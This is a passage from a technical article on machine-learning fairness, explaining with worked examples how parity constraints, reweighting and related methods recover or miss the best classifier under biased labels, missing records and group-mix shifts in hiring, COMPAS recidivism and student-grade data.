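| Equal opportunity | Yes, under the condition above | Yes, with 1 − 2ν in place of β | Yes, under two inequalities |
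| Equalised odds | Yes, under the same condition | No | No |
| Demographic parity | No | Yes, under the same condition as equal opportunity | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |

When positives are missing, equalised odds works because the corruption does not affect group B's unsuitable applicants. So the best classifier's false positive rate on the records is still 20% in both groups.

Mislabelling changes the false positive rate. Suppose the records include all of group B's applicants but label half of the suitable ones "unsuitable". The best classifier accepts 500 people in group B, and 300 of them are among the 750 in the group whom the records label unsuitable. Its apparent false positive rate is therefore 40% in group B, against 20% in group A, so it does not satisfy equalised odds on these records.

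The most accurate way to satisfy equalised odds on these records is to make decisions for group A less accurate, so that its error rates match group B's. Group B keeps its best classifier, while in group A the employer rejects 100 of the 1,500 strong applicants and accepts 400 of the 1,500 weak ones. True accuracy is then 72.5%, the same as with standard training, which again rejects all of group B. Equal opportunity gives 80%.

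Demographic parity has the opposite weakness. When positives are missing from the records, the best classifier accepts half of group A but only 140 of the 550 recorded people from group B. To equalise the acceptance rates, the employer must also accept about a third of group B's weak applicants. In the example, this brings true accuracy to 77.5%, better than standard training but below the 80% that equal opportunity reaches.

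Blum and Stangl write that demographic parity has similar limitations under mislabelling, but their counterexample involves missing applicants. Mislabelling removes nobody from the records, so the best classifier still accepts half of each group and satisfies demographic parity. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) gives a general condition under which demographic parity recovers the best classifier. With mislabelling alone, this condition reduces to the same inequality as for equal opportunity. It doesn't apply to missing applicants, because the proof assumes that the corruption leaves each group's acceptance rate unchanged.

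Reweighting increases the weight of group B's recorded positives until positives make up the same share of both groups. If only a tenth of group B's positives remain in the data, each counts ten times, which restores the original 400 positives to 100 negatives among strong applicants. If half the positives are instead mislabelled as negatives, each remaining positive counts three times. After weighting, strong applicants have 600 positives to 300 negatives and weak applicants have 150 to 450, so standard training accepts the strong applicants and rejects the weak ones.

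When records both omit and mislabel applicants, the two errors can leave the overall share of positive labels unchanged while still distorting the labels of suitable applicants. Suppose group B has 800 people, of whom 200 are suitable, and the best classifier is perfect. The records lose two-thirds of the unsuitable applicants, leaving 200, and mislabel half of the suitable ones. Of the 400 people in the records, 100 have a positive label. That is 25%, the same as in the true population and in group A, so reweighting changes nothing. But half of the people the best classifier would accept now have a negative label. Accepting them therefore gives the same training error as rejecting everyone in the group, and with slightly more mislabelling, standard training rejects everyone.

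In the published version of the paper, Blum and Stangl (2020) add calibration, which here requires that accepted applicants be equally likely to be suitable in both groups, and the same for rejected applicants. When positives are missing, requiring calibration can amplify the bias and do worse than standard training. In the example's records, 80% of group A's accepted applicants are suitable but only 29% of group B's, so the best classifier appears badly calibrated.

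Reweighting requires the employer to know what kind of corruption occurred, while equal opportunity works without that knowledge for all the combinations of corruption in the model. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) instead describes the suspected corruption as a network of probabilities linking true and recorded values, and trains a classifier to predict the true labels. This can handle corruptions that no parity constraint suits, but the result depends on how accurate the description is.

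### Noise that varies from person to person

In Blum and Stangl's model, every applicant has either an 80% or a 20% chance of being suitable (when η = 0.2). Real applicants vary much more. Sharma and Deshpande tested how much the result depends on this simplification.

Their method starts from the probabilities. If a member of group B is suitable with probability q, then after both corruptions the records show a positive label with probability

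(1 − ν)q / ((1 − c)q + c)

where c is the share of unsuitable applicants kept in the records divided by the share of suitable ones kept. In the example c is 10, so 80% becomes 29% and 20% becomes 2%. The numbers change but the order of applicants doesn't, so a suitable threshold for each group can still separate strong applicants from weak ones. Sharma and Deshpande show that the threshold set by equal opportunity corresponds to a true probability between 20% and 80% exactly when Blum and Stangl's two inequalities hold. Because nobody's true probability lies in that range, any threshold there gives the best classifier.

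The gap between 20% and 80% therefore makes exact recovery possible. Sharma and Deshpande first let the noise vary between applicants, as long as each applicant's chance of going against the best classifier's prediction is at most some δ below one half. The gap then runs from δ to 1 − δ, and the same inequalities, with δ in place of η, are enough for recovery.

This version needs one more assumption than they acknowledge. They treat equal acceptance rates and equal base rates as enough for the best classifier to satisfy equal opportunity on the true population. Suppose the classifier accepts half of each group and is always right about group A, but is wrong about 20% of those it accepts and 20% of those it rejects in group B. Both base rates are 50%, yet the true positive rates are 100% and 80%. The constraint would then rule out the best classifier even with perfect records.

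Sharma and Deshpande also drop the assumption of a gap and let the classifier abstain on people whose probability lies between δ and 1 − δ, for example by passing them to a human recruiter. They conclude that the constrained model agrees with the best abstaining classifier about everyone else, but one step of the proof still assumes that nobody falls in the middle range. The result is therefore more reliable when few people fall in that range, but many job applicants could.

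Their most general result covers any population and any type of classifier, provided that the best classifier stays best when the probabilities shift slightly, by an amount ε. But it allows only mild distortion. With ε = 0.05, the share of suitable applicants kept in the records must be within 5% of the share of unsuitable ones, so records that keep 10% of suitable applicants can keep only about 9.5% to 10.5% of unsuitable ones. The example, which keeps 10% of suitable applicants and all unsuitable ones, is far outside this range.

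### Unequal base rates

Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings, but they cite evidence that some crimes occur at similar rates across groups even though arrest rates differ greatly. Suitability for a job, however, may well differ between groups of applicants, for instance if they have had different access to training.

If the best classifier accepts a share p of a group, its true positive rate there is

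(1 − η)p / ((1 − η)p + η(1 − p))

This rises with p. When the best classifier accepts different shares of the two groups, it violates equal opportunity on the true population, and missing or mislabelled positives don't change that, so no parity constraint of this kind can recover it exactly.

Enforcing equal opportunity on such records does not always raise overall accuracy. If the best classifier in the example accepts 30% of group B instead of half, the group's base rate falls from 50% to 38%. The records still include a tenth of its suitable applicants. The best classifier's true positive rate is now 80% in group A and 63% in group B. The most accurate model that satisfies equal opportunity on the records uses the best classifier for group B, but rejects about a fifth of group A's strong applicants to lower that group's true positive rate to 63%. Its accuracy on the true population is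 75.3%, slightly below the 75.5% from standard training, which rejects all of group B.

Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, found the same problem in simulations. They generated artificial applicants, removed 40% of the minority group's positive examples from the training data, and trained a model with an equalised-odds constraint. When both groups had equal base rates, the model made nearly the same predictions as the best classifier. When the best classifier accepted 80% of the majority and 50% of the minority, the constrained model agreed with it on only 42% of minority cases on average.

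### How much data recovery needs

Blum and Stangl's theorem assumes unlimited data. Akpinar and colleagues tested it on finite samples using a seven-parameter logistic regression, with a minority share of 20% and η = 0.4. They varied the share of missing positives and averaged the results over 50 runs. They omit the −η from the recovery condition, but their settings satisfy the correct version.

| Training cases | Agreement of the constrained model with the best classifier |
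|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% |
| 3,000 | 94.2% |
| 30,000 | 98.2% |

With 300 cases and 90% of the minority's positives missing, the constrained model matched the best classifier on only about 64% of minority cases. With 3,000 cases, standard training came closer to the best classifier than constrained training did when 20% or less of those positives were missing. The constraint helped at almost every level of bias only when there were 30,000 cases. Adjusting the thresholds of a finished model, as Hardt and colleagues do, gave very similar results.

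These settings are demanding because at η = 0.4 even the best classifier is right only 60% of the time. With cleaner labels, less data should be enough. But missing positives make the usual difficulty with small groups worse. When more of the minority's suitable applicants are missing, the constraint could help more, but there are fewer cases for estimating the group's true positive rate.

### Applicants who are not missing at random

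The proof also assumes that positives go missing at random. In practice, an employer learns how well someone performs only after hiring them, and managers choose whom to hire partly on impressions that aren't in the records. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that discrimination by those managers can then make the data favour the disadvantaged group.

Suppose applicants with the same CV are of two equally common kinds, which a manager can tell apart by interview. One kind has a 90% chance of performing well and the other a 60% chance. The manager hires both kinds from group A but, out of prejudice, only the 90% kind from group B. In the hiring records, 75% of group A's hires and 90% of group B's performed well. An algorithm trained on these records that uses only CVs and group membership will therefore rate group B's applicants higher, although the two groups are equally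 good. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. In their model, the stronger the manager's prejudice against a group, the more the algorithm favours that group.

The effect depends on what the model predicts. If the label is the hiring decision, or if the records count everyone who wasn't hired as a failure, the model reproduces the manager's prejudice. Rambachan and Roth also assume that the employer measures performance fairly, which rules out mislabelling.

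*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes the opposite kind of selection, in which a firm deliberately hires the least productive minority applicants for a while to create a bad track record that would justify rejecting others later. Group B would then look worse than it is, as in Blum and Stangl's model, but the missing applicants would be the best ones instead of a random selection. An employer can't tell from the groups' success rates which of these processes produced its records, so it needs to know how past managers chose and assessed people before it picks a remedy.

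## Recidivism prediction scored on two test sets

The hiring records left out suitable applicants or mislabeled them. A training set can also have correct labels but the wrong mix of groups. In *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021) found that enforcing parity on such data can raise or lower accuracy on a population with a different mix, and they showed both results with the same pair of models.

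### One pair of models, two results

Maity and colleagues' main dataset was COMPAS, which covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, and records whether police arrested them again. The news organisation ProPublica compiled it in 2016 to audit a commercial risk score of the same name. Maity and colleagues trained their own models on it to predict who would reoffend. They divided the defendants into four groups by gender and race (white or non-white).

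They ran the experiment 100 times, each time training on a random 70% of the records and holding out the other 30%. They scored every model on two test sets:

- the held-out records as they stood, with the same group shares as the training data, in which men far outnumber women
- a subsample of the held-out records in which the four groups were equally common and the overall share of reoffenders was unchanged

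Both models came from the reductions method, which turns training under a fairness constraint into a series of ordinary training problems. Each round fits a logistic regression, then reweights the cases according to how far the error rates are from parity. The result is a collection of classifiers with a rule for choosing among them at random. The two models differed only in their tolerance for violations of equalised odds, which was 0.1 for the fair model and 10 for the standard model, so high that the constraint had no effect.

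| | Equal group shares | Same shares as training data |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, equalised odds | 65.2% (1.3) | 66.0% (0.9) |
| COMPAS, standard | 63.4% (1.1) | 66.8% (1.0) |
| Adult, equalised odds | 85.2% (0.4) | 84.3% (0.3) |
| Adult, standard | 84.8% (0.5) | 84.7% (0.3) |

The figures in brackets are standard deviations in percentage points. They are about as large as the differences between the models, so the models' order could easily reverse on a single split, although averages over 100 splits are more reliable. The pattern was the same on the Adult income data, with a tighter tolerance of 0.02, but the differences were smaller.

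If each model's accuracy within every cell stays the same, its overall accuracy changes linearly as cases from one population replace cases from the other. The two COMPAS models would therefore be equally accurate on a test set with about 31% of its cases from the equal-share population and 69% from the original one. Maity and colleagues expect real populations to move towards equal shares as injustice declines. This is doubtful for defendants, since few courts have as many female defendants as male ones.

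### The majority share at which parity starts to hurt

For two groups, Maity and colleagues worked out exactly when parity helps. They used a simpler constraint than equalised odds, under which the two groups must have the same overall error rate. Let R1 and R0 be the standard model's error rates for the majority and the minority, with R0 the higher. Let RF be the fair model's error rate, which is the same for both groups, and let m be the majority's share of the target population, where the model will be used. Then

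standard model's error = m × R1 + (1 − m) × R0 = R0 − m(R0 − R1)

fair model's error = RF

The standard model does at least as well whenever R0 − m(R0 − R1) ≤ RF, which rearranges to

m ≥ (R0 − RF) / (R0 − R1)

Suppose the standard model is wrong about 30% of the minority and 10% of the majority, and the fair model is wrong about 16% of each. The two models have the same overall error when the majority makes up 0.14/0.20 = 70% of the population. If the majority makes up 80%, the standard model's error is 14%, two points lower than the fair model's. In an evenly divided population, the standard model's error rises to 20%, four points higher than the fair model's. This is the same crossing point as for the aligned and conflicting examples, with the majority in place of the aligned cases.

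Standard training minimises error on the training mix, so the majority must make up at least 70% of the training data in this example. If it makes up 80% of the training data and 75% of the target population, the standard model is still more accurate on that population. Equal error rates improve accuracy only when the minority exceeds 30% of the target population, so a slight shortage of minority cases in the training data is not enough for parity to help.

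Levelling down removes the benefit. If the error rates can be equalised only by making the model wrong about 30% of the majority too, RF equals R0 and the threshold is zero. Parity then lowers accuracy on every population that includes members of the majority.

Maity and colleagues reproduced the crossing in a simulation. They trained on data that were 80% majority and varied the minority share of the target data. The constraint reduced accuracy when that share was below a certain level. However, the constraint was demographic parity, so the simulation illustrates the formula only loosely.

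### Why equalised odds keeps accuracy steady

Under equalised odds, accuracy does not depend on the group mix within each label, as Makar and D'Amour noted. Grouping the cells by label shows why. Overall accuracy is

Σ P(Y = y) × Σ P(A = a | Y = y) × acc(a, y)

where the outer sum runs over labels and the inner sum over groups. If equalised odds holds exactly, acc(a, y) is the same for every group with label y. The group shares within a label add up to one, so they drop out, leaving

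accuracy = P(Y = 1) × TPR + P(Y = 0) × (1 − FPR)

Suppose 45% of defendants reoffend, and in every group a classifier flags 60% of those who reoffend and 30% of those who don't. Its accuracy is 0.45 × 60% + 0.55 × 70% = 65.5%, whether women make up a tenth of the reoffenders or half. If 36% of defendants reoffend instead, accuracy rises to 66.4%.

Approximate parity gives a weaker guarantee. If the groups' accuracies within each label differ by at most g points, a new group mix can change overall accuracy by at most g points. On COMPAS, the fair model's accuracy changed by 0.8 points between the test sets, and the standard model's changed by 3.4. On Adult, the fair model's accuracy changed by 0.9 points and the standard model's changed by only 0.1, because an unfair model's gains and losses across groups and labels can cancel out by chance.

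Asiaee and Aryan show that a developer can also use the four-cell average to predict accuracy before collecting any labels from the target population. The true and false positive rates come from the old labelled data, the group shares come from the new population, and standard methods can estimate the new base rates from unlabelled cases. As long as the error rates within the cells haven't changed, a developer could estimate which of two models will be more accurate on the new population.

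### When parity recovers the best classifier

Accuracy can be steady without being high. Maity and colleagues also worked out when training with parity on a skewed sample produces the best classifier for the target population.

In geometric terms, each classifier is a point whose coordinates are its error rates in the cells, so two groups and two labels give four coordinates. Since a developer can randomise between classifiers, as the lender did between cutoffs, the attainable points form a convex shape. A population's mix of cells sets a direction, and the most accurate classifier is the point furthest in that direction. If the mix changes, so does the direction, and a different point may become the most accurate.

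The classifiers that satisfy equalised odds lie on a flat slice through this shape, where the groups' error rates are equal within each label. At any given point on the slice, a population's overall error depends only on its label shares. If the training and target populations have the same label shares, each point has the same overall error in both, so the fair classifier with the lowest training error also has the lowest target error among fair classifiers. If the best classifier for the target is on the slice, training with the equalised odds constraint will find it given enough data, however rare the minority is in the sample.

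The full theorem also allows label shares to change somewhat. Parity recovers the target's best classifier if and only if that classifier is still the best point on the slice under the training data's label shares. A corner of the shape can remain the best point even when the direction turns quite far. In the hiring example, the missing applicants lowered the share of suitable people from 50% to 44%, and equalised odds still recovered the best classifier.

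A larger change can make parity harmful even though the best classifier is fair. Maity and colleagues show this using a triangle of attainable points with one side on the fair slice. The invented numbers below produce such a triangle. Within each population, the two groups are the same size and reoffend at the same rate, which is 10% in the training population and 50% in the target. The developer can choose among three classifiers.

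| | Reoffenders flagged | Others flagged | Training accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0% in both groups | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Uneven | 50% in one group, 0% in the other | 0% | 92.5% | 62.5% |
| Best for target | 90% in both groups | 20% | 81% | 85% |

Standard training selects the uneven classifier. That classifier violates equalised odds, as does every random mixture that includes it, so training with that constraint selects the classifier that flags nobody. This lowers accuracy on the target by 12.5 points, even though the target's most accurate classifier satisfies equalised odds.

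The theorem also requires the target's best classifier to be fair, which is a strong condition. It holds under what *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) calls label shift across groups, in which people with the same label have the same distribution of features in every group. Any classifier that uses only those features then has equal error rates across groups. For COMPAS, Maity and colleagues argue that equal group shares are enough if the labels are about equally noisy in each group, but they report no test of this. The credit scores, which were most accurate for white borrowers, show how the assumption can fail.

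### A minority that shrinks from 25% to 1%

Maity and colleagues tested the result in a simulation where its conditions hold. They generated two-dimensional data with two groups and two labels, drawing each of the four combinations of group and label from its own normal distribution. In the target population, each combination made up 25% of the cases. In the training data, they varied the minority's share from 2% to 50% of the sample, split equally between the two labels, and kept half of all cases positive.

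Over 100 runs, the fair classifier's accuracy on the target stayed almost constant as the minority share varied. It was consistently higher than the standard model's until the two met at a minority share of 25%. The standard model's accuracy was lowest at 5%, where there were enough minority cases to distort the fit, much as outliers do, but too few for the model to learn them properly. At 1%, it ignored the minority and misclassified one whole minority cell, which left it with close to 75% accuracy on the target.

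When the minority made up 10% or less of the examples with each label, the standard model could do better than the fair classifier on test data with the training mix. In one example at 10%, the fair classifier was 1% less accurate on that data but 3% more accurate on the target data.

### When error rates do not carry over

All these results assume that a classifier's error rate within each cell is the same in the target population as in the training data. Neither the simulation nor the COMPAS experiment tests this assumption. The simulation draws each cell from a fixed distribution, and the equal-share COMPAS test set is a subsample of the same county's records.

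According to *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022), the equalised-odds gap stays the same after a shift if the model's inputs have the same distribution as before among people with the same group and label. A change in defendants' ages could break this condition. Suppose a model flags 80% of one group's reoffenders who are under 25 and 40% of the older ones. If half of the group's reoffenders are under 25, its true positive rate is 60%. If only a quarter are under 25 in a different court, the rate falls to 50% and no longer matches that of a group whose rate stayed at 60%, even though groups and labels are defined as before.

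Even when the cells carry over, label shares may change. If a court sees more women, and women reoffend less often than men, the overall share of reoffenders falls. The equal-share test set does not show this effect because Maity and colleagues held the share of reoffenders constant.

Balancing the training data relies on the same cells. The developer resamples or reweights the data until group and label are independent, instead of constraining the model, and gives each case the weight P(Y)P(A)/P(Y, A). Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) tested when this works in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*. In most of their experiments, a model classified images of handwritten digits as above or below 5. They replaced the top of each image with coloured noise that correlated with the label. In one variant they added a green cross as a second misleading feature, and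 in another they made the colour depend jointly on the label and the bias attribute. They also predicted whether readers found Amazon reviews helpful, after adding artificial endings to common words as the bias attribute.

| Task and training data | Accuracy on data like the training data | Accuracy with the correlations removed | Worst-group accuracy with the correlations removed |
|---|---|---|---|
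| Digits, unbalanced | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Digits, balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Digits with second feature, balanced | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Digits with joint colour, balanced | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |
| Reviews, only labels balanced | 65.8% | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| Reviews, labels and endings balanced | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% |

Balancing worked well for the simple digits but failed with the green cross, because the data were balanced only for colour and the cross still predicted the label. When the cross stopped predicting the label, error rates changed within the cells, as they would with defendants' ages.

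The joint colour is a different problem, which Schrouff and colleagues explain with a smaller example. Suppose a feature equals 1 whenever the label or the bias attribute is 1, and the data are perfectly balanced. When the feature is 1, the label is positive two-thirds of the time, so the best prediction is positive. Everyone with the attribute has the feature, so the classifier marks them all as positive, including those whose label is negative. It makes no mistakes for people without the attribute.

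Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing gives the best classifier, with the same expected loss for any mix of groups within each label, if two conditions hold. First, among cases with the same label, the features that bear on the label must be independent of the bias attribute. Second, in the balanced data, those features must contain all the information in the inputs about the label. These conditions generally hold when the label causes the features and its correlation with the attribute is purely spurious, as with the simple digits.

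They usually fail when the features cause the label. A review's text affects whether readers find it helpful, and the artificial endings were originally unrelated to the rest of the text. Balancing selects reviews partly by their labels, which creates a correlation between the endings and the useful text. The balanced model was steadier, but its accuracy on its own training mix was 57.4%, well below the 65.8% of the model with only the labels balanced. Recidivism prediction looks more like the review task than the digit task, since a defendant's age and circumstances come before any new offence.

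Adding a parity penalty when training on balanced data does not reliably help. Schrouff and colleagues added one that pushes a model towards equalised odds. It made little difference with the simple digits, greatly improved worst-group accuracy with the joint colour, and reduced it to chance with the green cross. For the reviews, they used a demographic parity penalty, which kept accuracy stable across mixes when they trained on the original data but worked less well after balancing.

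A similar problem arose in a real task, detecting blond hair in CelebA photographs. On a balanced test set, balancing the training data raised accuracy from 79.1% to 83.9% and worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%. An equalised-odds penalty on the original data reduced the gap in error rates almost to zero, but the error rates for one label were very high, and worst-group accuracy was only 14.6%.

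Later work has not produced a simple rule for when balancing helps. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) finds that common explanations don't match experimental results, and notes that the kind of causal analysis Schrouff and colleagues recommend is hard to apply. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) looks for the group proportions that make a model most robust, rather than aiming for equal proportions. Maity and colleagues compared the fair model only with the standard one, so their COMPAS result does not show whether parity would beat a standard model trained on reweighted data.

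### What the COMPAS labels measure

The accuracy figures for COMPAS measure how well a model predicts arrests, and many offences never lead to an arrest. Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated*, point out that the difference between re-arrest and reoffending is related to race, partly because police patrol some areas more heavily than others. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) gives the example of a model that uses a defendant's neighbourhood, which may correctly predict that someone from a heavily policed area is more likely to be arrested again, even if that person is no more likely to commit a crime.

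Both COMPAS test sets use the same recorded labels, so the change in ranking is valid for predicting re-arrest, but we can't tell from it which model better predicts reoffending. Unequal policing also distorts the error rates that the constraint equalises, just as mislabelled applicants distorted them in the hiring records.

The share of reoffenders is unreliable too. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in the commonly used two-year file. Among people it could not follow for two years, ProPublica correctly dropped those with no new arrest but mistakenly kept those with one. This left 998 extra reoffenders in a file of 7,214 people and raised the apparent reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Barenstein found little effect on the COMPAS score's accuracy or its false positive and false negative rates. But if a model were trained on this file and used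 on real defendants, the share of reoffenders would differ between the two groups, so the simple version of the recovery result would not apply.

Bao and colleagues conclude that such data are a poor benchmark for fairness methods, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) cites advice against demonstrating new methods on COMPAS. Researchers still use it, sometimes with a warning. For example, *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) uses it only to illustrate a testing procedure and treats re-arrest within two years as an imperfect proxy.

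Detention also affects the data because, as Bao and colleagues note, researchers can observe a new arrest only if the defendant was free. If judges detain people of different races at different rates, error rates measured among released defendants may not hold for everyone a court has to assess.

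## Student records scored against clean and biased labels

Nobody can score a recidivism model against offences the police never discovered. To learn how biased labels affect a comparison, researchers have instead treated a set of records as correct, added a known bias to a copy, trained models on the copy and scored them against both versions. Below, the original labels are "clean" and the altered ones "biased".

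Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, did this with simulated data and with COMPAS. For COMPAS, they treated the re-arrest labels as correct, then randomly changed some of them depending on the protected attribute. In one version they also dropped records until both groups had the same share of positive labels. They measured fairness by the ratio of the groups' rates of positive predictions, which is 1 under demographic parity. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives the model finds.

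They then compared classifiers that differed only in how strongly training enforced parity. The fairer classifiers were less accurate when scored against the biased labels but more accurate when scored against the clean labels, where their lead over standard training grew as the label bias increased.

When Wick and colleagues instead left the groups' base rates unequal, parity lowered accuracy at low levels of label bias, even against clean labels, and raised it only once there was enough bias. To see why, suppose hypothetically that 50% of group A and 40% of group B are truly positive, and a parity constraint raises B's rate of positive predictions to 50%. If the biased records put B's rate at 38%, parity increases the error in that rate from 2 points to 10. If they put it at 20%, parity reduces the error from 20 points to 10.

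The data on which a method enforces parity also matter. In another experiment, Wick and colleagues removed positive examples of the protected group from the training data only. Two methods that enforced parity on those data overcompensated, favouring the protected group on the test set and losing accuracy. A third method, which enforced parity on unlabelled data without the selection bias, stayed close to parity and was more accurate than standard training.

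### Four sets of student records

Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, ran a larger test on real student records. They looked for data in which male and female students passed at similar rates and assumed these data were fair. They treated male students as the disadvantaged group because those students passed slightly less often in three of the four datasets.

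| Dataset | Students | Share male | Gap in pass rates | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese course at school | 649 | 40.9% | 5.7 points | 84.6% |
| The same, with some passing girls removed | 532 | 50% | 0 | 81.2% |
| Online science and technology (STEM) course | 7,040 | 81.7% | 2.5 points | 48.2% |
| Online social science course | 7,632 | 11.6% | 2.6 points | 48.7% |

To create label bias, they lowered every male student's score before applying the pass mark:

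biased score = score − β × s + random noise

Here s is half the range of the scores, and β sets the strength of the bias. If grades run from 0 to 20 and β is 0.3, each male student loses 3 points, so one with 12 usually drops below the pass mark of 10 and one with 17 still passes. Female students' scores change only by the noise.

They also removed students in three ways to create selection bias:

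- Random selection removes male students regardless of their results.
- Self-selection removes mostly male students with low scores, as when only the best-qualified members of a group apply.
- Malicious selection removes male students who passed and female students who failed.

They trained random forests, decision trees and neural networks on data with increasing amounts of each bias. They reported results mainly for the random forests, which were the most accurate and stable.

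Without any fairness step, label bias did the most damage. Random selection did almost no damage, because the remaining men were still typical of the group. The other two kinds of selection did little harm on the online courses unless the bias was extreme. But when Legast and colleagues kept only nine weakly predictive features, the forests relied more on gender and became less fair. With those features, forests trained with no men at all were at least as good overall as those trained on the full clean data, even on the STEM course, where removing the men left only about 1,300 students. Having no men in the training data kept these forests from learning a false link between gender and results.

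### Which measures each bias distorts

Label bias distorts any measure that compares predictions with labels. Suppose 80 of 100 boys and 80 of 100 girls actually pass, but the records wrongly list 30 of the passing boys as failing. One model predicts the recorded result for every student, and another predicts the true result.

| | Repeats the records | Predicts the true results |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on biased labels | 100% | 85% |
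| Equalised-odds gap on biased labels | 0 | 60 points |
| Accuracy on clean labels | 85% | 100% |
| Equalised-odds gap on clean labels | 37.5 points | 0 |
| Gap in predicted pass rates | 30 points | 0 |

The equalised-odds gap is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. On the biased labels, the correct model appears to have a false positive rate of 60% for boys, because 30 of the 50 boys recorded as failing actually passed. A model can satisfy equalised odds on biased labels by repeating every unjust decision, so legal scholars cited by Legast and colleagues call such measures "bias preserving". The same measure reveals the bias when it is calculated on clean labels.

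The gap in predicted pass rates, which measures demographic parity, doesn't change with the labels used for scoring because it uses only predictions. Legast and colleagues found the same for a measure of whether similar students receive similar predictions. But label bias distorted accuracy, equalised odds and an index of how unevenly the benefits of predictions are spread across individuals.

Selection bias distorted all five measures, though less than label bias did at its worst. It affects demographic parity because it changes who is in the test set. After self-selection, the remaining men are unusually strong students, so a model that is unfair to men can appear fair. After malicious selection, a fair model appears to disadvantage them.

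### Eight methods under label bias

Legast and colleagues compared eight methods, three of them versions of the same technique. On the STEM course, equalised-odds post-processing, massaging (which changes training labels) and leaving gender out of the inputs all looked good against the biased labels but lost a lot of accuracy against the clean ones. Two versions of reject-option classification, which changes uncertain predictions, looked poor against the biased labels but were the best methods against the clean ones.

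Equalised-odds post-processing, a version of the lender's method from the credit study, calculates error rates from the biased labels. Passing a man who was wrongly recorded as failing counts as a false positive, so nothing in the method favours restoring men's true pass rate. In a few cases it reduced the equalised-odds gap measured on clean labels, but accuracy usually fell, so some methods involve a trade-off even on clean labels.

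Massaging ranks students by how likely they are to pass, then changes borderline men's labels to "pass" and borderline women's to "fail" until the pass rates match. Suppose a dataset has 820 men and 180 women, half of each group truly pass, and 164 of the passing men are wrongly recorded as failing. Men's recorded pass rate is then 30% and women's is 50%. If massaging makes equal numbers of changes in each direction, it must promote about 30 men and demote about 30 women, which gives both groups a rate of about 34%. Every demoted woman truly passed, so each demotion adds a wrong label, and even if every promotion corrects one, the total stays at 164.

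Leaving out gender causes a similar problem on this course. The model must learn one rule for everyone from labels that mostly belong to men, so it probably predicts that too many students of both genders will fail. Legast and colleagues found that leaving out gender reduced accuracy only when label bias affected most of the dataset. On the other datasets, it usually raised accuracy.

Reject-option classification changes only predictions the model is unsure about, from "fail" to "pass" for men and from "pass" to "fail" for women. One version aims for demographic parity, a target that label bias doesn't distort. The course's gender mix probably helped too. Most of the uncertain students would be men, so the method could correct many men's predictions while wrongly changing few women's. In the balanced school data, this version reduced accuracy when there was little label bias.

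The other successful version aims for equal opportunity. It uses the biased labels only to compare students recorded as passing, so predicting a pass for a man whom the records wrongly fail does not count against it. Equal opportunity could withstand mislabelled positives in the hiring model for the same reason. The mislabelling in that model was random, but the grade penalty mainly affects men near the pass mark, so the men still recorded as passing are stronger than average. This version's results varied between datasets.

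### When students are missing

Suppose 200 men and 200 women take a course, and half of each group pass. Malicious selection removes half of the passing men and half of the failing women. This leaves 50 passing and 100 failing men, and 100 passing and 50 failing women. All the remaining labels are correct.

A perfect model passes 33% of these men and 67% of these women, so it appears very unfair, even though it passes men and women at equal rates in the full population. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that if selection works against one group but not the other, even the true probabilities violate demographic parity on the selected sample, unless the features carry no information about the label. Enforcing demographic parity on that sample therefore misses the best classifier, as it did with the missing job applicants.

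Reweighing avoids this by not changing the labels. It gives each passing man and each failing woman a weight of 1.5, and everyone else a weight of 0.75. Each of the four combinations of sex and result then counts as 75 students, which restores the equal shares of the full population. Massaging relabels 25 failing men as passing and 25 passing women as failing. All 50 new labels are wrong, so it adds label bias to data that had none.

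The STEM course showed the same pattern. Under malicious selection, four methods improved accuracy and demographic parity on the clean test set: reweighing, leaving out gender, and reject-option classification with either equal opportunity or average odds (the mean of the gaps in true and false positive rates). On the biased test set, the same methods appeared to reduce accuracy without improving parity. Massaging and the demographic parity version of reject-option classification improved parity on the biased test set but favoured men on the clean one.

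Self-selection makes the men in the records look stronger than the women. Massaging and reject-option classification can only raise men's results and lower women's, so they widened the gap.

The table gives Legast and colleagues' overall judgement of each method on clean test data, excluding the most extreme levels of bias. "Restores" means the results came close to those of a model trained on clean data, and "harms" means the method added significant unfairness.

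| Method | Label bias | Malicious selection | Self-selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Helps | Restores | Restores |
| Massaging | Helps | Harms | Harms |
| Leaving out gender | Helps | Restores | Restores |
| Equalised-odds post-processing | No help | No help | No help |
| Calibrated equalised odds | No help | Harms | Harms |
| Reject option, demographic parity | Restores | Harms | Harms |
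| Reject option, equal opportunity | Mixed | Mixed | Harms |
| Reject option, average odds | Mixed | Mixed | No help |

Calibrated equalised odds gives some randomly chosen people their group's average score, which loses information about them without correcting any label. Leaving out gender did well partly because gender was only weakly related to the results in the clean data, and Legast and colleagues expect this method to do worse where other features reveal a person's group. They did not test methods that impose a constraint during training, such as the one in the COMPAS experiment on group shares, because such methods can select weaker members of a minority over stronger ones.

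### Whether the result is built in

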